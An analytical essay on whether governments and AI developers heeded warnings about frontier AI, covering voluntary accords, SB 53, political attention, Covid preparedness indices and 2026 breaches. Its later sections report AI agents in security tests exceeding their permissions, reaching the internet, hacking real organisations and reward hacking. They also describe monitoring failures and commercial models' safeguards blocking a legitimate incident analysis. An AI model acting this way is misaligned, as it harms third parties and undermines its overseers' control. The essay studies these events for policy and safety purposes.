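Speed is the strongest argument for leaving some measures voluntary. David Robinson, who recently left a senior safety role at OpenAI, told AP that the time between generations of models "is measured in weeks". Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and by early June Trump had ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before their release. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it. By contrast, SB 53, which followed a stricter bill that had failed the year before, took almost nine months to go from introduction to signature and three more to take effect.

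Supporters also argue that companies and specialist auditors understand the technology better than officials do. The Cato Institute points out that the accord lets companies choose their auditors, so nobody has to wait for a government to license them, and that signatories can update their standards as models change. A fixed legal threshold such as 10^26 operations may soon cover the wrong models. To address this problem, California requires one of its departments to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027, but adopting them would take further legislation.

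There is some evidence that voluntary measures work. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers were publishing safety frameworks before any law required them to. The legislature largely copied what the better companies did, and it might have written a worse law without their example.

But the legislature also found that some developers were not reporting consistently or fully enough, and the audits described earlier found promises that companies had not kept or had weakened. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a former adviser to the FTC, told AP that self-regulation has consistently "failed to work". She also noted that the companies' promises under Biden included specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports, which the new accord lacks.

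Nobody has run a clean comparison of binding and voluntary measures. The largest developers are subject to SB 53, the accord and their own frameworks at once, so when a developer improves its security, outsiders can't tell which of the three caused the change. Companies that volunteer for a measure may also be the ones that would have behaved well without it.

Voluntary measures have two weaknesses even when signatories keep their commitments. First, they don't bind companies that never signed. The Cato Institute concedes that a new developer could ignore the accord, at least until courts treated it as the standard of care. Second, competitors who agree on standards among themselves risk antitrust suits. Crowell & Moring thinks the accord may raise antitrust concerns because it commits signatories to meet regularly for this purpose. A law that set the same standards for everyone would largely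 avoid both problems.

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) found that governments and firms often prefer softer arrangements, which may be less precise, be less binding, or give third parties less power. The case for adaptability is mainly an argument for less precision. If nobody knows which safeguards next year's models will need, it makes sense to leave them out of a statute. But a legislature can leave the details open and still make the duty binding if it empowers a capable agency or court to decide what the duty means in each case, as Congress did with the Sherman Act.

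Of the six measures, the EU's comes closest to this design, with general duties, a detailed code that is easier to revise than the law, and a regulator that can withdraw a model from the market. Its success depends on the AI Office having enough skilled staff to judge a frontier developer's safeguards. A vague duty enforced by a weak agency would leave companies to interpret the rules for themselves, much as they do under a voluntary accord.

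## Whether political attention without enforceable measures counts as heeding

Politicians usually discuss a danger before they pass laws against it. AI has received plenty of political attention since 2023, from local hearings to the UN Security Council, but most of it has produced no enforceable measures. A government that only acknowledges a warning hasn't heeded it. Holding hearings and negotiating declarations does take effort, though, and may lead to laws later. Whether this attention deserves any credit depends on what the politicians were paying attention to and what they did next.

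### Counting mentions and witnesses

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) found 1,889 mentions of AI in the legislatures of 75 countries and territories in 2024, up from 1,557 in 2023 and more than nine times as many as in 2016. The researchers searched for the phrase "artificial intelligence" and counted each session once, however often members used it. A day-long debate on losing control of AI would count the same as a passing remark about AI in dairy farming.

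Countries that discuss AI more tend to pass more laws about it, but there are large exceptions. Between 2016 and 2024, Spain's legislature mentioned AI 1,200 times, more than any other country's, and passed 11 AI laws. Portugal and Russia passed 20 each with far fewer mentions. Members of the US Congress proposed 221 AI bills in 2024 and passed four.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 18 witnesses at congressional AI hearings in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The share of witnesses from industry rose from 13% in 2017–18 to 37% in the Congress that began in 2025, while the share from academia fell from 26% to 15%. A growing share of the testimony therefore comes from the companies that new rules would bind.

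Counting witnesses at AI hearings gives the same weight to those who argue against rules as to scientists who ask Congress for a safety law. In September 2025, a House subcommittee held a hearing on whether to block state AI laws, and the Republicans' three witnesses all favoured blocking them, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025).

### How much of the attention goes to catastrophe

Members of Congress can talk about AI regularly without mentioning the dangers in the main warnings. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes an April 2026 roundtable where members worried about federal staff giving sensitive data to chatbots, AI-made pornography of real people, and military AI that might refuse to kill. Stanford HAI sorts congressional witnesses into 12 subjects, including energy, education and privacy, but catastrophic risk is not one of them.

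The blog post *What Washington Says About AGI* tries to measure Congress's attention to advanced AI directly. In January 2026 its author had one AI model search for every member's public statements and another score them. The search found nothing substantial about AI for 151 members. The post lists 21 members who seem to take AGI seriously, but describes seven of them as concerned mainly or only with beating China. The other 14 are less than 3% of Congress. The author checked some of the quotes and scores and calls the scores noisy, so these numbers are only a rough guide. They also predate the summer's attacks by AI agents.

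Some members of Congress take the case for catastrophic risk seriously when they hear it. At a House hearing in June 2025, Beall (2025) testified that America was in two races, one with China for commercial and military advantage and another of "humanity against time and our own creation", which got less attention because it was harder to understand. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Dusty Johnson's reply that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many committee members.

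Researchers could separate the different subjects politicians discuss when they mention AI. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) studied what members of 33 parliaments say about AI and work. A broad multilingual search found 19,411 possibly relevant speeches. The researchers classified each one and kept 5,317, of which 3,076 directly connected AI with jobs, wages or working conditions. The same method would work for catastrophic risk, and it would show whether a rise in mentions of AI had anything to do with the main warnings.

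Some subjects turn into law more easily than others, so it matters to separate them. In September 2024, California's governor signed three bills against election deepfakes, and 12 days later he vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) uses this kind of evidence to argue against the claim that talk of extinction distracts politicians from present harms. Its argument seems right for California, where bills on present harms were more successful.

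Not everyone thinks catastrophic risk needs more attention. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises one of the two main arguments for existential risk, that capable AI systems would tend to seek power. It argues that, now that policymakers are interested, supporters need to make a stronger case than they have so far. A government that accepted this criticism could have a good reason to ignore the warnings.

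### What the public thinks

Polls also mix general unease with fear of catastrophe. The National reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. The answers don't show what people feared. Some might want slower development because they worry about their jobs or electricity bills. In another poll, 73% of voters opposed data centres in their communities.

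*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the wording of the 2023 extinction statement. In a 2024 survey, only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed. Neither result shows how much the public would sacrifice to reduce the risk, because people can agree that it should be "a global priority" without saying what they would give up. People can also hold mixed views, and Stanford HAI found that both optimism and nervousness about AI rose worldwide in 2025.

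### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley in November 2023, France hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India hosted the AI Impact Summit a year later. The summits' subject widened as their names changed. In Paris, 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI, but the United States and Britain refused. In New Delhi, 86 countries, including the United States and China, and two international organisations endorsed a declaration.

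Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the New Delhi text contained no concrete commitments. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". India had passed one AI-related law between 2016 and 2025, according to ThePrint (2026). The New Delhi text received more signatures than the 2025 text, but perhaps only because it was easier to sign. Counting signatures could therefore wrongly suggest that governments were heeding warnings far more in 2026 than in 2025.

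In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created more permanent institutions, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to advise governments and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where they can exchange views. Neither can make binding rules. The Dialogue's opening in September 2025 concentrated on AI's social, economic and scientific effects, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The panel has since called for stronger protections after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, as Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026) reported.

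The Security Council first met about AI in 2023. In its debate of September 2025, many countries' concerns were about disinformation, cyberattacks, extremism and unequal access to AI, according to Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda*. A year later, losing control of AI was a main subject. On 23 September 2026 the Council heard from Amodei, Altman, Bengio and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, asked for frontier AI to require a licence, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) lists Amodei's requests:

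- agreements that ban using AI to develop biological weapons
- common standards for testing models
- stronger systems for evaluation and verification
- international reporting of serious safety incidents

The British Foreign Secretary, Ed Miliband, said that governments should heed these warnings, according to WAM's *AI leaders urge UN safeguards to maintain human control over advanced systems* (2026). France wanted an international framework, and China wanted stronger regulation and emergency response mechanisms. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, opposed a global regulator. He told the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand", and urged governments to develop their own expertise.

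The United States and China, the two largest AI powers, were also talking directly. Before Trump met Xi on 24 September, Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported that their governments had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. After the meeting, Axios reported that the two sides had agreed on an incident channel and a continuing dialogue. The agreement resembles the last item on Amodei's list, but the discussions began before he spoke to the Council.

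### What political scientists expect of attention

John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* explains why American officials take up some problems and leave others alone. Kingdon described three mostly separate streams: problems that people notice, often because of a crisis or an alarming statistic; proposals that specialists work on for years; and politics, including elections and the public mood. Change becomes likely when somebody joins all three during a "policy window", which may be brief.

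The Hugging Face attack was the kind of crisis Kingdon had in mind. In a letter on 10 August, members of Congress asked the Speaker for immediate open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that by September, lawmakers in both parties were floating proposals because they feared that developers might lose control of their models. The problem was visible and proposals existed, but the president opposed new regulation. On Kingdon's account, politics was the missing stream, so more reports about the danger wouldn't have been enough.

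Kingdon also distinguished the list of subjects that officials are paying attention to from the much shorter list of subjects they are about to decide on. Mentions, hearings and summits mostly show what is on the longer list. A bill with a scheduled vote is a better sign that a subject has moved to the shorter one.

Anthony Downs was more pessimistic about how long attention lasts. In *Up and Down with Ecology*, a 1972 article on the environment, he described an "issue-attention cycle". A problem exists for some time before the public notices it. People then become alarmed, but are confident that society can solve it quickly. They gradually learn how much a solution would cost and lose interest. Downs expected this cycle for problems that hurt only a minority at any one time and whose causes benefit many people. Catastrophic AI risk fits both conditions, since the catastrophe hasn't happened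 and hundreds of millions of people use the products.

The fall from 131 congressional witnesses in 2023 to 102 in 2025 could be the start of such a decline, although 102 is still far above the 18 of 2022, and the attacks of 2026 revived interest. Downs also noticed that institutions governments create during the alarm often keep working after the public has lost interest. Safety institutes, which several countries set up or announced after Bletchley, are an example, and those in Britain and the United States have each survived a change of government.

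Murray Edelman argued in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) that political attention can do harm, because people who believe that somebody is dealing with a threat stop demanding action. In his account, governments often calm the public with symbols while organised interests keep most of the practical benefits. His examples included regulatory laws as well as speeches. Even a binding law can be symbolic, because a government can leave a popular law in place while quietly underfunding the agency that enforces it.

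In *Recasting the Warning–Response Problem*, a 2010 article on warnings of war, Christoph Meyer and colleagues distinguished several problems that people tend to lump together when they say a warning "failed". Decision-makers may not have received the warning, may not have believed it, may have believed it but put other matters first, or may have given it priority and still not acted. The remedy depends on which happened. A briefing helps decision-makers who haven't heard the warning, but those who heard it and disagree need better evidence.

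The 151 members of Congress with no substantial statements about AI may not have really received the warnings. Trump has received them, but The National reports that he called anxieties about AI a "hoax", which suggests that he doesn't believe the main warnings. Miliband apparently believes them, and he presented AI as a priority when he told the Security Council that it would be central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. All three cases would look much the same in a count of countries without a comprehensive law on frontier AI.

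### How promises became duties

The best argument for giving credit to political attention is that before legislators can pass enforceable rules, they have to agree that a problem exists, what to call it, and what a company could reasonably do about it. In AI, the requirement to publish a safety framework went through these stages in public.

| Date | Step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Governments discuss severe AI risks at Bletchley | None |
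| May 2024 | Companies at Seoul promise to publish safety frameworks | None |
| November 2024 | The EU AI Office publishes the first draft of its code of practice | None |
| July 2025 | The final code appears | Optional way to comply with the AI Act |
| August 2025 | The Act's duties for general-purpose models begin | Binding, but without fines |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | Binding from January 2026 |
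| August 2026 | The European Commission gains the power to fine developers | Binding, with fines |

A safety framework went from a voluntary promise to a duty in a signed law in 16 months. Legislators later copied the Seoul promises, so anyone who dismissed them as talk at the end of 2024 would have missed their usefulness. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a broader version of this argument in the 2025 debate, according to a United Nations transcript. He said countries had agreed on rules and built institutions for other dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons and aircraft.

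Measures adopted before there is agreement can also be easier to reverse. President Biden issued his executive order on AI without waiting for Congress, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A rule that both parties had slowly come to accept might have lasted longer.

But the order of events doesn't prove that one caused the next. The European Commission proposed the AI Act more than three years before it set up the AI Office in May 2024, and so before the extinction statement and Bletchley. Those two events may have influenced the code's provisions for frontier developers, but Europe would have had an AI law without them. In California, the veto of SB 1047 was at least as important as Seoul. The governor commissioned an expert report, which warned in June 2025 of "irreversible harms" and proposed transparency and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 followed three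 months later.

California's SB 53 turned only the weaker part of the Seoul promise into law. It requires large developers to publish a framework, but not to promise to stop if the risks get too high. Abbott and Snidal thought that governments sometimes use soft law as a step towards harder law but often prefer it for its own sake. The New Delhi declaration could turn out to be a step towards binding rules or an arrangement that governments prefer to keep soft.

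### When attention replaces action

The United States gives the clearest evidence against counting attention as heeding, because the amount of federal activity on AI hardly changed between 2024 and 2025 while policy reversed direction. Stanford HAI counted 59 AI-related regulations from federal agencies and the White House in 2024 and 58 in 2025. The 2025 total includes Trump's orders to remove barriers to AI development and to challenge state AI laws in court.

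The tone in Congress changed too. thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford on two appearances by Altman. Under Biden, senators discussed how to rein AI in, and Altman proposed an agency that would license powerful systems. At Altman's first major hearing of Trump's second term, senators discussed how to build more AI, and he no longer supported that kind of requirement. Both hearings would raise any index of political attention.

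At the Security Council, Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" in September 2025 and opposed a global regulator again in September 2026. In between, AI agents broke out of a test and attacked a company, and the heads of leading developers warned the Council in person. The greater attention didn't change the American position on global regulation, though it may have helped produce the narrower agreement with China.

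Edelman's theory predicts that attention prevents action, but this is harder to show. Without the White House accord, Congress might have passed a law in the autumn of 2026, or it might have done nothing. Polls offer a partial test. If the accord reassured people, the share who say AI is developing too fast should fall in later surveys even though companies' legal duties have stayed the same.

### Would it have happened anyway, and what did it cost?

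One way to tell whether a government or company heeded a warning, or only appeared to, is to ask what it would have done without the warning. We can't observe that directly, but we can check whether the response came soon after the warning, whether it addresses the same danger, and whether people cited the warning as their reason. Laws against deepfakes fail this test as responses to the extinction statement because they address a different harm. SB 53 does better because it specifically addresses catastrophic risk and follows years of debate on that subject.

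The other question is whether anyone made a sacrifice. A government can spend money, accept slower growth, or quarrel with a powerful industry, and a company can give up revenue or time. Signing a declaration of principles requires very little sacrifice, so signatures are very weak evidence of heeding. They still have some value as evidence, since the United States and Britain presumably had some reason for refusing to sign in Paris.

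The cost of a measure shows whether people are serious, but not whether the measure is effective. An incident channel between Washington and Beijing might cost less than one fighter aircraft and prevent a war, while a country could spend billions on safety research that achieves nothing. A cheap measure is worth having if it would change what happens in an emergency.

The table applies both tests to six responses. The judgements about what would have happened anyway are necessarily uncertain.

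| Response | Likely without the warnings? | Cost accepted | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi declaration | Yes, in some form | Almost none | Acknowledgement |
| Security Council briefing of September 2026 | No | Almost none | Acknowledgement |
| Safety frameworks promised at Seoul | Some of them | Small for most companies | Between acknowledgement and costly action |
| UK AI Security Institute | Probably not | About £66 million a year | Costly voluntary action |
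| Anthropic's delayed training run | Unclear | At least six weeks | Costly voluntary action |
| California's SB 53 | Probably not | New duties, with small fines | Enforceable duty |

The Security Council briefing shows why both tests are necessary. It probably would not have happened without the warnings, but the countries that attended gave up nothing by listening.

### A graded answer

Acknowledging a warning should not count as heeding it, but it is worth recording because it shows that the government received the warning and that a later failure to act wasn't due to ignorance. Credit for acknowledgement should expire if no concrete step follows, so that a government can't keep getting it by repeating the same concern at successive summits. Two years is a fairly generous deadline for a first step, since the Seoul promises led to a signed state law in 16 months. Larger steps, such as treaties,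 may need longer.

Voluntary action that requires sacrifice counts as heeding if the warning was a reason for it. It lasts only as long as the people in charge want it to, as the weakened pause pledges showed, so an assessor has to check it again every year. An enforceable duty is a more durable form of heeding because it still applies after a chief executive or minister changes her mind. Edelman's argument is a reason to check duties too. A duty should get no more credit than a voluntary promise if the regulator has no staff to investigate.

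The grades measure how firmly somebody has committed to a response, and are only weak evidence of how much protection it gives. A law that required developers only to publish a one-page statement would get a higher grade than Britain's institute, though it might do much less good.

Giving a whole country one grade also makes little sense. By December 2026 California had an enforceable duty on frontier developers, while the federal government was trying to limit such laws. The federal government had still done more than acknowledge the warnings. It had ordered a voluntary system for examining models before release and agreed on the incident channel with China, and both change what officials do. But Kratsios told the Security Council that governments should develop their expertise, and the budget of the American institute, CAISI, hasn't grown in three years. If Congress gave CAISI the $100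 million that Obernolte thinks it needs, the United States would be heeding the warnings by the standard its own representative proposed, even without a global regulator or any new duty on companies.

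## What real emergencies reveal about measured preparedness

A grade for how well a government or company heeded a warning is based on what it did before anything went wrong. Only an emergency or a realistic rehearsal can show whether those preparations work. AI has had few emergencies, but public health offers a useful comparison because researchers published a preparedness score for almost every country shortly before Covid-19 began to spread.

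### The best-prepared countries on paper

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index in October 2019. They scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 using laws, plans and other public information. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* describes the six categories in the score: preventing outbreaks, detecting and reporting them, responding quickly, health system capacity, compliance with international norms, and overall vulnerability to biological threats.

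The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second. By official counts, Covid-19 later killed more people in the United States than in any other country, and in the first months of the pandemic the United Kingdom's death rate was among the highest in western Europe.

Researchers soon compared the scores with death rates in many countries. If the index measured preparedness well, its correlation with death rates, on a scale from −1 to 1, should have been clearly negative. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* found a correlation of 0.31 in the first half of 2020. Countries with better scores had therefore tended to record slightly more deaths per million people, though the scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation between countries. The correlation was 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation, in which the World Health Organization sends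 outside experts to assess a country. The two scores had a correlation of 0.82 with each other, so close agreement between two assessments doesn't make either of them a good guide to what will happen.

Other early studies reached similar conclusions. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* examined members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries (36 of them, according to *Comparison of the Bulut Index-Beta method and Global Health Security Index*). A study of 195 countries by Baum and colleagues, cited in *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases*, also found that the index predicted countries' responses poorly.

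### Counting the dead properly

The relationship between index scores and death rates changed as the pandemic went on. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major European Union countries and the United Kingdom, at most 28 countries. Early on, the correlation between score and death rate was 0.52, meaning that countries rated as better prepared tended to have higher death rates. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55. The correlation with the case fatality rate, the share of known cases that end in death, was −0.74.

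*Analyzing the GHSI puzzle* traces most of the early result to three causes. Countries with high scores tended to have older populations, the virus reached them sooner, and countries differed in how accurately they recorded Covid-19 deaths. A country with few tests and poor records can report a low death rate even when many people are dying. A well-prepared country may therefore look worse because it records more of its Covid-19 deaths.

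*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) corrected for these problems one at a time. The table shows how the death rate changed with each extra 10 points on the index, 300 days after a country's first reported case. A ratio below 1 means better-prepared countries had lower death rates.

| Deaths counted | Ratio for each extra 10 points | Range of uncertainty |
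|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 1.03 | 0.93–1.14 |
| Adjusted for unreported deaths | 0.93 | 0.83–1.04 |
| Adjusted for unreported deaths and age | 0.90 | 0.81–1.00 |

After both corrections, 10 more points were associated with about 10% fewer deaths, though the range extends to 1.00, which would mean no effect. The association was stronger 100 days after the first case, with a ratio of 0.84 and a range of 0.75 to 0.95. Preparation may have helped most at the start, before less prepared countries had time to catch up.

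Anyone comparing Covid-19 death rates ought to correct for age and unreported deaths. That makes it less of a concern that the researchers knew the embarrassing result before they chose these corrections, even though almost any index can look good with enough adjustments. The critics who dismissed the index in mid-2020 seem to have been too hasty.

### What the index could not see

The corrected effect is still modest. If each 10 points cut deaths by 10%, a country scoring 30 points higher than another would have about 27% fewer deaths, but actual death rates differed many times over. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared 59 countries by excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years. This measure avoids disputes over the cause of each death, but according to the paper, the differences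 between countries remain only partly explained.

One reason is that the index scored what countries had more than how well they used it. A country can have excellent laboratories and still lose weeks, as the United States did in February 2020 when its first test kits were faulty. Public documents also don't show whether a president will follow the pandemic plan or whether people will trust official instructions. The assessment of 24 countries' readiness for AI relies on the same kind of evidence, so it could mislead in the same way.

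Some kinds of preparation also seem to matter more than others. In the 2024 study, the Joint External Evaluation's score for detecting outbreaks was more strongly linked to lower death rates (0.73) than its scores for prevention (0.84) or readiness to respond (0.85). The ranges overlap, so this order is uncertain, but it is plausible because a government can't respond to an outbreak it hasn't noticed. Slow detection was a large problem in AI too.

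### How long the AI breaches of 2026 went unnoticed

In 2026, AI agents from several companies got into other organisations' computer systems while their developers were testing or training the agents. The breaches were tiny compared with a pandemic and, as far as the public knows, injured nobody, but they tested companies' and governments' preparations under real conditions.

The table gives the dates of four sets of breaches. Most of the dates come from the companies' own accounts. Those for the Medicare portal, which belongs to Australia's public health insurance scheme, come from Australian government documents.

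| Breach | When it happened | Developer found out | Developer told those affected | Public announcement | Event to notice | Event to announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | 20–21 July | Hugging Face 16 July, OpenAI 21 July | 9–10 days | 5 and 10 days |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | 84 days | 98 days |
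| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | 88–117 days | 91–120 days |
| Google: three companies | May | Late July | No date given | 18 September | Unknown | 110–140 days |

The ranges for Anthropic and Google are wide because the companies gave only the month of their earliest incidents.

The Medicare case has the most detailed records of how a government reacted. In November 2026 the Australian government released nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges into a timeline. OpenAI's security team had documented the access by 12 August, up to 55 days after it happened, but sent no notice for another 29 days. The total delay was 83 days in Australian time, counting from the access on 19 June. The 84-day total mixes an American date with an Australian one.

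OpenAI told the Australian government that it had spent the time after discovery "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking is reasonable to avoid false alarms, but OpenAI took about twice the 15 days that California gives developers to report a critical safety incident. The Californian law probably wouldn't cover a breach this minor, though. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

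The government was slow too. OpenAI sent its notice to a mailbox for security tips from the public, and staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, first noticed it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach only on 19 September, nine days after the email. A minister's representative suggested briefing the institute soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised". Having the institute would raise Australia's score on most measures of readiness, but it apparently had no set role in responding to an AI incident.

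*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which Anthropic began on 23 July because of OpenAI's announcement two days earlier. Anthropic had found all three incidents by 24 July, notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. Most of the delay of three months or more therefore came before anyone had searched the records. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time it published hadn't noticed the breaches either.

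Google's breaches happened in tests run by Irregular, the security company whose tests also led to Anthropic's. Irregular told the affected AI developers in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Google confirmed its breaches about seven weeks later, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said it had made sure the three companies knew, and had not needed to announce the breaches because its safety checks had worked as intended. Google's model did stop in all three cases, but only after entering real companies' systems. Other developers could have learned from that, as Anthropic learned from OpenAI.

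### The warnings OpenAI missed

Hugging Face is the only affected organisation in the table known to have caught the intruders itself. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week and had already closed the weaknesses and replaced the affected credentials. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after that announcement. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled.

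OpenAI responded more slowly than the nine or ten days in the table suggest. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents, but on-call staff decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand how significant the agents' behaviour was. They rebuilt the affected system and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet. OpenAI stopped the activity about eight weeks after staff first noticed signs of it.

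OpenAI had a monitoring tool, people on call and an incident response plan, but it lacked a reliable way to get a worrying observation from the team that made it to someone who understood it and could stop the tests. Measuring budget or headcount would not have revealed this problem.

### How much a few breaches can show

There are only four cases, and they aren't independent. OpenAI was responsible for two, and the other two stemmed from the problem with Irregular's tests. The average of the four delays would therefore be a poor estimate of how quickly the industry generally responds to incidents.

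Most of the evidence also comes from the companies whose conduct is in question. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to investigate the breach, but only the events of 7 to 13 July. That excluded the weeks when staff missed the warnings and the week after 13 July, when the agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems. The public knows about those weeks mainly because OpenAI chose to describe them. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but outsiders can't tell what else it might have left out.

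As with Covid-19 deaths, an organisation that counts incidents carefully can look worse than one that doesn't. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it went back through billions of training and test runs. A developer that never searches its records has no breaches to announce, and may appear safer than OpenAI or Anthropic. The number of disclosed incidents is a poor measure of safety unless we also know how thoroughly each company searched.

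Successful prevention is even harder to count, because nobody writes a report when a test environment contains an agent and the agent gives up. Anthropic's review is unusual in giving the total number of runs. Its three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But we can't tell how many of the other runs were harmless because a safeguard worked and how many because the agent never tried to reach a real system.

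### Did the companies see it coming?

AI developers had foreseen this kind of attack in broad terms. OpenAI's safety framework already covered dangerous hacking abilities before July. Mengesha (2026) notes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all set capability thresholds at which a model would need stronger safeguards. Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting".

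OpenAI had also long known about the kind of cheating that drove its agents, which were looking for answers to a test they couldn't solve honestly. In its August account, OpenAI compared this to a well-known example from about a decade earlier, in which an agent playing a boat-racing game kept collecting points instead of finishing the race.

The companies had planned less well for a safety test causing an emergency. They had foreseen that criminals might use a model to do harm, but seem to have worried less about what it might do during a test. To measure how well a model can hack, developers turn off many of the safeguards that customers' versions have. Anthropic admitted that a test containing only fictional targets can appear low-risk, and that it needed to think about such threats differently.

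OpenAI was already monitoring the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident. An assessor who asked in June whether OpenAI monitored its agents could correctly have answered yes without learning that these tests were unmonitored. The Global Health Security Index had the same weakness when it gave a country credit for laboratories without measuring whether their tests would work.

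### What changed afterwards

All the organisations that described their response in detail made changes. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. After a severe alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI has also set clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. These changes directly address the failure of 27 June, because the burden of proof now falls on whoever wants to continue.

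Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious runs. It promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on outside testing companies, and was arranging an independent review by METR. Irregular said it had fixed all known problems on its side. The attackers had moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day.

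The Australian government set up a taskforce to examine how it handles AI incidents and whether OpenAI had broken the law. It also asked for the old portal's data to be moved to a better-protected website, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By November, the breach had strengthened the case for the AI safety law the government was considering for 2027.

However, new written rules don't show that people will follow them in an emergency. We will know that OpenAI's 30-minute rule works only when a severe alert arrives at an inconvenient moment and the person on call stops an important test.

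### Why response gets less attention than prevention

Prevention aims to stop incidents, and response capacity limits the damage when prevention fails. Mengesha argues that developers' safety frameworks concentrate on prevention and say little about how companies, governments and operators of vital services would work together in an emergency. Mengesha still thinks prevention deserves the most effort, but doubts that even a 99% reliable safeguard can contain every failure.

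Mengesha attributes the imbalance to economic incentives. A developer that pays for standby staff, shares its emergency plans and agrees to slow down when others are in danger bears the whole cost, while the benefits are spread across everyone who might have been harmed. Each company would therefore rather let another one pay. Publishing a detailed plan in advance also limits a company's options in later negotiations with regulators and competitors. A warning system needs constant maintenance, so it tends to decay in quiet years until nobody sees much point in funding it.

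Prevention also protects outsiders, so this argument doesn't by itself explain why companies fund it. They probably do so because a developer can do much of it alone and needs it to release a product. Rehearsing a joint response requires several organisations, and nobody has authority over all of them.

The incidents fit this account fairly well. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach to a public mailbox, apparently because it had no better channel ready. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack using leading commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so measures meant to prevent attacks hindered the response to one. Hugging Face switched to a model it could run on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. It advised others to have such a model ready before an incident.

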